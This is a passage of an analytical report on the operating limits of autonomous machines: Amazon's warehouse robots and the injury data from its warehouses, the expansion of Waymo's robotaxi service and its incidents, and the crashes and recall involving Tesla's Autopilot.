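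Amazon said at Vulcan's launch that the robot could handle about three-quarters of the items in stock and would call a person for the rest. Vulcan can reach the limit of its domain unusually safely. If the arm cannot grip a soft toy, it can leave the toy on the shelf, and nobody is in danger while a worker comes to help. But Amazon still needs a worker nearby for the remaining quarter. O'Brien saw the same division of labour during a demonstration, when a stacking arm's crates began to topple. An employee switched the arm off, found a weak spot in the pallet, rearranged the crates and restarted the arm.

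Amazon has also dropped some robots. Scout, a six-wheeled cooler that delivered parcels along pavements, worked in a less controlled setting than any of the others, and Amazon ended its field tests in 2022. Amazon dropped Blue Jay, a system of several arms working together, a few months after presenting it in October 2025. Blue Jay worked only in the warehouse, so a controlled setting does not guarantee that a machine will pay.

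### DeepFleet

When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it also announced DeepFleet, a generative AI model that it said would coordinate the fleet's movements and cut travel time by 10%. Amazon Robotics' technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes an earlier stage of the work, in which engineers trained four models to predict what a fleet of robots will do next. They hope to use such models to forecast congestion and choose routes, but they were still developing those applications and report no travel-time measurements.

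Each model receives recent information about the robots on a floor, such as where they are and where they are going. A robot can only drive forward some number of grid points, turn, load or unload, or wait. The engineers tested the models on seven days of traffic from seven floors left out of the training data. They had each model predict 60 seconds ahead and compared the predictions with what the robots had done.

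| What the model looks at | Size (parameters) | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot and its nearest neighbours | 97 million | 8.7 metres | 3.4% |
| The floor as a network of connected points | 13 million | 10.8 metres | 14.2% |
| Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 metres | 9.6% |
| The floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 metres | 186.6% |

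Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If the true share is 20%, an error of 3.4% means a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%. So a model given data only on each robot's surroundings predicted congestion quite accurately, and did better than one nearly nine times its size that was given data on the entire floor. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the engineers trained the models on different amounts of data.

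Amazon calls these foundation models, the term for large models that developers can adapt to many uses. But they were built around robots on a warehouse grid and are able to produce only predictions about those robots. Neither the robots' task nor their contact with people has grown.

A wrong prediction also doesn't have to cause a crash. In the engineers' simulations, a separate rule reserves grid points for one robot at a time, and a robot that needs an occupied point has to wait. If the live system has a similar rule separate from the model, just as a haul truck's emergency stop is separate from its planner, the model's mistakes will mostly cause queues. But a shared model could cause queues in hundreds of warehouses at once.

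If the 10% saving is real, each robot could make at most 11% more trips. For a million robots, that would be equivalent to adding up to 110,000 machines. The true gain would be smaller because robots also spend time waiting and charging. More trips would not automatically speed up picking, since each station already keeps a queue of shelves ready for the worker. Amazon could benefit by using fewer robots per station or by asking the worker to pick faster.

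### What the robots save

In October 2025, the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected further automation to save about 30 cents on each item by 2027 and to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States. By 2033, when Amazon expected to sell twice as many products, that number could exceed 600,000. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team, not its overall hiring strategy. It also pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season.

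The estimate is large but not absurd. In 2023 Amazon delivered 7 billion items on the same or the next day. Saving 30 cents on each would come to $2.1 billion a year, without counting slower deliveries. The 160,000 avoided hires equal a little over a fifth of the 740,000 people working in its American warehouses that year.

Avoided hires are hard to check because nobody can observe how many people Amazon would have employed without the robots. If sales grow more slowly than the team expected, Amazon will also hire fewer people, and observers may wrongly attribute the difference to the robots. Earlier plans may also have been too optimistic. According to one interviewee quoted in the US Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), the only source for both claims, Amazon had meant to automate its warehouses by 2025 and had sometimes released robots that had failed its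 own safety tests.

To get these savings, Amazon uses a growing range of specialised machines. One carries shelves, another moves carts and a third sorts parcels. A more general robot would have to do each job better than the machine designed for it, in warehouses that Amazon has already adapted to those machines.

### Injuries at the edge of the floor

The robots can bring a new shelf face to a station every six seconds, all day. The worker there has to reach, crouch and lift at the pace the employer expects, and that pace can cause injuries even if no robot touches anyone.

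Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using annual records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. Severe injuries, defined as those that caused workers to miss days of work, were 40% lower at the robotic sites, while non-severe injuries were 77% higher.

The net effect depends on how common severe and non-severe injuries were initially. Suppose a conventional warehouse has four of each per 100 workers. With those percentages, a robotic one would have 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5. The total would fall only if severe injuries had initially been almost twice as common as non-severe ones.

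The robots take over the long walks and much of the heavy lifting, which would explain the drop in severe injuries. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to faster work. During Prime Day and the weeks around Black Friday, when orders surge, sprains and strains increased more at robotic sites than at conventional ones. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), some workers at robotic sites reported targets two to three times as high, but also described the work as "not physically exhausting".

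Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random, so the robotic sites may differ in other ways, such as the products they handle. Such differences less easily explain the increase during busy periods, because the products and the building stay much the same when orders surge.

The investigative news outlet Reveal, however, found that serious injuries were more common at robotic sites from 2016 to 2019, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after Amazon introduced robots. This may not contradict Burtch and colleagues, who class an injury as non-severe if the worker moves to lighter duties without missing a day. Reveal may have counted such injuries as serious.

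Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022, both for all recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) and for injuries that caused workers to miss days of work. It published no figures with this claim. The claim about missed work fits the study, but the claim about all recordable injuries does not, unless conditions improved after 2020, which is possible.

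The Senate committee's majority staff, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, studied Amazon's warehouses as a whole, including those without robots. They interviewed 135 workers and calculated injury rates from the records employers file with the federal safety regulator.

| Recordable injuries per 100 workers | Amazon warehouses | All large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
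| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, because its own have 1,400 on average. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the comparison is mostly with itself. Its injury rate in 2023 was 36% higher than the average for all American warehouses, including Amazon's, which was 4.8 injuries per 100 workers. When the staff compared Amazon with only the other warehouses, its rate was nearly double theirs in each year from 2017 to 2023.

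In its reply, Amazon stresses that its recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its lost-time injury rate by 75%. Nearly all of the fall in the recordable rate came in 2020, and 2019 had been an unusually bad year. Measured from 2017, the decline is only about 10%. If more than 37% of the recordable injuries in 2019 involved lost time, the rate of the other, less serious injuries must have risen.

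Amazon also argues that speed cannot be the cause of injuries, because its deliveries became faster while injuries fell. But it attributes the faster deliveries to moving products closer to customers and removing steps along the way. Those changes would shorten deliveries without changing how fast workers pick, so the faster deliveries are little evidence about the effect of picking speed.

Amazon's own research might offer better evidence on pace, but Amazon and the Senate staff describe it differently. When the pandemic began in March 2020, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for being slow and gave them more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, found that both changes reduced the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. According to the Senate staff, senior leaders refused, partly because they were worried about productivity. Amazon says its economists found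 the analysis flawed and the company never used it. The injury rate dropped sharply in 2020, but so much else changed that year that we can't tell whether these two changes caused the drop.

A Washington State judge heard six weeks of evidence, including testimony about Soteria, and threw out the state's citations against Amazon. The judge ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the ruling was upheld on appeal. This is a success for Amazon, but it does not prove that the pace is safe.

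Another internal team, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker's risk of a lower-back injury increased after 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. The Senate staff say Amazon declined to enforce the limit after testing how it would affect customers. Amazon says the project tested forced breaks and found that they did not help.

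If each pick counts as one movement, workers in Kiva's example, who make 500 picks an hour, would reach the limit of 1,940 in less than four hours. Spread evenly over the shift, the limit allows 194 picks an hour. At that rate, the imaginary bookseller would need about 64 pickers per shift instead of 25, and would lose most of its saving over the 75 workers it had before. The comparison is rough because some picks require more bending than others and Amazon's actual pace may be lower.

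The robots would also stay behind their fence and bring the shelves on time at 194 picks an hour, so a safety assessment that considers only collisions would give the same result at either pace. The employer sets the pace. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what each site's team achieves, adjusted for things like the season. If faster robots help most of the team pick more, the expectation can rise for everyone.

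Amazon could reduce the strain on workers without slowing the work. It has changed its software to store more products between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which it says cut the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5%. Its Vulcan robot is meant to take over the highest and lowest shelves, where people have to climb or crouch. Workers could also pick at full speed for part of the shift and do something else for the rest. Some Amazon sites have started rotating workers this way, but workers told Senate staff that they are often moved between the jobs with the highest rates of strain injuries.

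## Waymo's robotaxis and their widening service area

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States and keeps adding to the places where its cars may go. Robotaxis drive among cyclists, delivery vans and pedestrians who carry no transmitters and have had no training, while most of Amazon's robots are fenced off from workers and mines are closed to the public.

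### How the cars stay in their area

A Waymo car works inside a mapped area, on the kinds of road and in the weather that Waymo has approved. In its filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, Waymo calls these conditions the "approved scope of operation", which is equivalent to an operational design domain (ODD). One of these filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes how Waymo narrowed that scope after a car drove into floodwater in April 2026. Waymo changed the cars' maps and the controls that restrict driving in bad weather.

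These limits are rules, but they are harder to break than rules a private owner has to follow. Passengers can't take a car outside the service area, and Waymo, which owns the whole fleet, applied the new flood limits to all 3,791 cars on the day of the accident.

As a Level 4 system, the car must stop itself safely if something fails. If it can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant gives the car information or advice but does not steer it, according to the definition in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

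A mine can also keep its trucks out of trouble by controlling the other traffic. Waymo can't make road crews update its map or send a crowd home. The nearest equivalent in California is a law requiring robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of emergency scenes that the emergency services mark off electronically.

### From three cities to fifteen

In October 2023, Waymo's cars were driving without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Most of the expansion since then happened in 2026:

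- In December 2025, Waymo offered rides in five American cities and hoped to reach more than two dozen by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).
- In July 2026, it was about to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*.
- In August, California approved a larger service around San Francisco and Los Angeles and new ones in Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.
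- In September, the first members of the public got rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.
- In October, Waymo opened its San Antonio service to everyone and included the airport, as it announced in *From the road* (2026). It also added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

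By November Waymo was in 15 cities, three times as many as a year earlier. In Denver its cars face regular snow, which the cities in Waymo's published safety record don't have.

Waymo approaches each new place with trials on a closed course, then phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In Germany, for example, it planned to begin by mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Before releasing a new version of the system, Waymo checks it against its own acceptance criteria and sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough to drive without a human.

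The public can check much less of this evidence than Waymo's engineers can. The only evidence Waymo publishes in detail is its crash record in cities where it has driven for a long time. It argues that a good record there is a reason to trust its process to produce similar results in new areas. This argument is reasonable for another sunny city with similar streets, but weaker for snow or freeways, where Waymo must deal with hazards it has not faced on the same scale.

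The American regulator, NHTSA, also expects domains to grow. Companies need an exemption from the agency to sell or commercially operate vehicles that don't meet its design standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says that fixed conditions for such vehicles are often impractical, because a small, slow, local service can grow to include "entirely different capabilities". The agency now writes conditions that it can loosen or tighten later. States may set their own limits, and California has done so.

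### The comparison with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

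The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in each county. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. They also raise the number of injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

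Without that last correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those benchmarks are probably too low, if anything.

The results differ a great deal by type of crash. This table shows the crashes in which anyone was hurt.

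| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear. A robotaxi can keep its distance from the car ahead, but it has little control over an inattentive driver behind, and Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. Some robotaxis may also have surprised the driver behind by braking when a person would not have.

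The 95% figure is based on only three Waymo crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only when it has obtained the police report, and some reports don't arrive in time. If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 78%.

Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to Hawkins's article on an earlier update at 170 million miles. Waymo's own description of the method shows several gaps. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a Waymo is not necessarily safer than a sober person driving a new car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, it found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for cars from 2018 to 2021, although the drivers of those cars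 were not all sober either. The benchmark also doesn't account for the time of day, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

The comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If somebody swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash isn't counted. This restriction is reasonable because police data leave out untouched vehicles too, but robotaxis may stop in odd places more often than people do.

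The record also combines many versions of the software, although strictly the count of miles should restart with each update. Waymo replies that researchers commonly group versions and that most of the miles are recent. Its overall result has been fairly stable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, was the first comparison and covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. It found 85% fewer injury crashes, but this was based on only about three crashes by Waymo.

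Waymo's injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The similarity of Waymo's rates across areas is decent evidence that its cars could do about as well on the streets of another warm city. The comparison provides no evidence about driving in snow, and Waymo excludes freeways from it because the company has driven too few miles on them.

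### When stopping does harm

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in the road for answers.

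During a blackout in San Francisco, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a public hearing. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

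The cars were still within their domain, since they were on mapped streets and had instructions for dark traffic lights. But conditions had changed, and stopping was no longer safe, because hundreds of cars waiting at dark lights can block a city's streets to ambulances, while a single one is only a nuisance.

Remote assistance failed because all the cars needed it at the same time. If 1,500 cars each need help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute, about 13 assistants working without a pause can keep up. If a blackout makes each car need help every ten minutes, the company needs 150. A company that staffs for an average day will therefore have far too few assistants in a blackout. An expert quoted in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* called for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. How far Waymo was from having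 enough staff is hard to judge, because it declined to tell the hearing how many cars each remote operator looks after. It had been just as reticent with state regulators in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Waymo responded by making the cars less cautious. It had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small. It now gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency procedures. Fewer cars will stall if they request confirmation less often, but people will also have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

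San Francisco's streets filled up again six months later, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. As the crowd left, robotaxis blocked intersections and delayed some people for more than three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show, KQED reports. Waymo said the batteries of several cars had died in the traffic, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire.

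Here too, the map, roads and weather were within the domain, but the crowd had changed. This time the date was known in advance, and Waymo could have kept its cars away from the waterfront for the evening. Waiting was again a poor fallback, because an electric car that waits long enough runs out of charge and can't move even when the road clears. A car should also stop for or steer around a lit firework, which is difficult if it doesn't recognise it. Daniel Lurie, San Francisco's mayor, wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

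Pulling over as a fallback can itself injure someone. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her before coming to a stop. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. The only safe thing to do with a person under the car was to stay still, although pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane for other traffic.

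Cruise's car was on a street where it was supposed to work, and its brakes and steering followed the software's commands. But the software put the car in the wrong safe state, because selecting the right one required understanding what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

### Cars that should have stayed put

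In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses with flashing lights but then drove past them while children might have been crossing. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses, and the problem began when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it move off, according to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

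The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected to the fault and no collisions, and it had corrected the software on every car by 17 November. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts and said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

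*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January and said they had continued after the update. One of them shows why new software was not enough. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were out.

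Six vehicles passed that bus, according to the NTSB, and five of them had human drivers. The robotaxi was the only one known to have stopped first, and it would have correctly stayed stopped if the remote assistant had not answered. In all these cases, the cars were well inside their domain, since school buses are ordinary weekday traffic, and they could have safely stayed stopped. The remote assistant was supposed to catch the car's errors but introduced one, much as technicians at the Jimblebar mine overrode trucks that had correctly stopped for a bank of earth.

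In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. On faster roads, the software could respond to possible deep water by slowing down instead of stopping.

The water had made an approved road impassable to cars. Waymo first narrowed the domain to exclude more times and places with a flood risk, while it worked on a permanent fix. The change took less than a day, and that speed is an advantage of setting limits by rule. But such limits also let Waymo redraw the boundary after any accident so that the accident falls outside it. Stopping before the water would have been far better than driving into it, though a car that stops on a fast road in heavy rain may be hit from behind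 or reached by rising water.

On freeways, Waymo's cars face these problems together and at higher speed. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began returning them on 25 June.

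The remedy did not work. In the autumn, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to Paoletto. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every city, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company pointed out that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Later that month, it recalled 4,488 cars because Waymos had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it did not yet have a final remedy, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

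These cars did leave their domain in a practical sense, because a closed lane is not approved for traffic, even if the map had not changed. If a mine's staff forget to close an area in the software, the mine can correct its own procedure. Waymo's cars have to recognise cones themselves, because road crews set them out without telling the company.

At 65 miles an hour, a car also has fewer good options once it has made a mistake. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the rate European rules aim for, it needs about 120 metres to stop. It then stands still in a lane where everyone else is driving at 65. Stopping among road workers is better than driving past them at speed, but only if the car slows down before it reaches them.

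### Why the area has to grow

Unlike a mine's owner, who decides where rock is picked up and delivered, Waymo leaves those choices to its passengers, and it can serve a trip only if both ends lie in its service area. If that area contained half of the places people in a region want to travel between, and they chose both ends at random, Waymo could serve only a quarter of trips. Enlarging the area to cover 70% of those places would nearly double that share, to 49%. The effect is smaller in practice because real trips are mostly short, but adding an airport or a freeway can still be worth more than adding many square miles of quiet streets.

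Within one city, Waymo's limits don't seem to put people off. In 2025 it overtook Lyft to become San Francisco's second most-used ride-hailing service, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). It did so even though robotaxi rides in the United States still cost more than other ride-hailing.

In December 2025, Waymo was selling 450,000 rides a week, up from 250,000 in April, according to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, which credits CNBC. That is about 21 rides per car per day across the 3,067 cars in that winter's recall. The IEA estimates that Waymo's early cars cost more than $100,000 each and newer ones around $70,000. If a $70,000 car lasts five years at 21 rides a day, the car itself costs less than $2 per ride.

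The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi ride, so a robotaxi could save more than $10 on a ride that costs $20 to provide. Waymo then has to pay for remote assistants, cleaning, depots and maintenance. On these figures, a single robotaxi could plausibly pay for itself, but Waymo also has to pay for engineers, maps and tests. At 450,000 rides a week, every $1 billion a year of those additional costs adds about $43 to each ride. With five times as many rides, it would add less than $9, which the saved wages might cover.

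Alphabet does not report Waymo's profit or loss separately, so outsiders can't check how large these costs are. Investors are clearly paying for growth. Waymo has sought more than $15 billion at a valuation near $100 billion, according to a caption in Hawkins' article. That valuation is about $25 million for each of its roughly 4,000 cars.

Waymo therefore has a much stronger reason to widen its domain than Rio Tinto, which can make money from its trucks without sending them outside the Pilbara. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Waymo had 4,000 to 4,500 cars, planned to enlarge the fleet fivefold, and was preparing to enter another dozen American cities and ten other countries. Each of those places needs its own maps, tests and permits, and the IEA says this city-by-city work is one of the things slowing robotaxis down. The forecasts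 the IEA collects for 2035 range from 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis worldwide, most of them still in 40 to 80 cities.

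## Driver assistance used outside its declared domain

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can take them all off the freeways with one decision. Tesla, which sells its cars to the public, largely left buyers to decide where to use Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

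Tesla declared a domain for basic Autosteer. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the feature as "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", which vehicles enter and leave only by ramps. The owner's manual had given similar advice in 2016, but the car let drivers switch Autopilot on elsewhere.

### Three crashes in Florida

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across a four-lane highway in front of a Tesla driving on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*. The truck driver should have given way, but the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, and the Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. Autopilot did not react either, because Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing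 traffic. Highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps have no crossing traffic, which is a good reason to use Autopilot only there.

In its full report, the NTSB separates "hard" constraints, which the car imposes, from "soft" ones, which are instructions to the driver in the manual. One hard constraint was that Autopilot would not start unless the driver wore a seat belt. The limit on road type was soft, even though the car could usually identify the road from satellite positioning, a commercial map and speed signs. Autopilot used this information to limit its speed. On an undivided road earlier in the trip, it would go no more than 5 miles an hour over the speed limit, while on the highway where the driver died it would have gone up to 90.

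Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads would therefore have required a stricter definition of a suitable road, but little new equipment. Tesla's software classed US Highway 27A at Williston as a "preferred" road, although side roads crossed it. The manual was also vague, recommending Autosteer in one passage for "highways and limited-access roads", which a driver could reasonably take to include Highway 27A.

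The car also did little to keep the driver's attention. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that. Above 45 miles an hour, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel. A United Nations rule adopted around that time called for a warning after 15 seconds.

NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a nearly identical crash in Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway and across a highway, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit its trailer at 69 miles an hour without braking, killing the Tesla's driver.

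Eight weeks later, in Key Largo, George McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while Autopilot was on. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

### Who should enforce the limit

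After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers of Level 2 systems build in safeguards that restrict them to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that they had. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method", as quoted in NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). The NTSB later found that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a check contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

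Tesla holds that the driver operates the vehicle, is responsible for it, and must keep hands on the wheel at all times. This position has some merit, since all three drivers could have prevented the crashes by looking at the road, and at Williston and Delray Beach a truck driver had also failed to give way. NHTSA closed a first investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people monitor automation poorly, and adds that they become complacent when a system works well for a long time. Drivers in mines similarly came to trust haul trucks to stop for them. The risk also extends to people other than the driver, such as the couple at Key Largo, who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

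General Motors' Super Cruise, by contrast, engages only on highways the company has mapped in advance. The drawback is that General Motors has to map each additional road before customers can use the system there. An infrared camera on the steering column also tracks the driver's head. The NTSB considers this better than measuring force on the wheel, because a person can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

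Limiting which roads Autopilot could run on would have prevented its use at Williston, Delray Beach and Key Largo, but would not have helped in every crash. The NTSB investigated four crashes of partly automated cars between May 2016 and March 2019 and found a distracted driver in each. Two of the four, at Culver City and Mountain View in California, happened on freeways, where Tesla meant people to use Autopilot.

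### The recall

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

Thirteen of the remaining 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

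Many of these drivers had plenty of time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure the time. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and a driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 105 metres to stop. One fatal crash, in Virginia in July 2023, involved a truck turning across a rural highway, as in Williston seven years earlier.

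Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autosteer on 12 December 2023. The company said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but was acting to resolve the investigation. The recall was a software update, and about 98.8% of the cars had received it by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

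- an optional setting that turns off the cruise control as well when the driver accidentally overrides the steering, so that the car slows noticeably;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in some models.

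Tesla made the second change because drivers could use Autopilot off the highway. They still could after the change, but the car checked them more strictly in some places. Even after a recall of two million cars, Tesla left it to drivers to keep Autopilot within its declared domain.

### What happened after the update

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked. It had already found 20 crashes in updated cars.

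| Type of crash | Before the recall | In updated cars, by April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's front hits a vehicle, person or object | 211 | 9 |
| Car loses grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver turns off the steering by accident while the cruise control stays on | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crash types hardly changed after the update. Frontal crashes made up 45% of the total both before and after, and accidental overrides about a quarter, even though one of the changes targeted them. Twenty crashes are too few to rule out a real improvement, but they give no sign that the update reduced one type more than the others.

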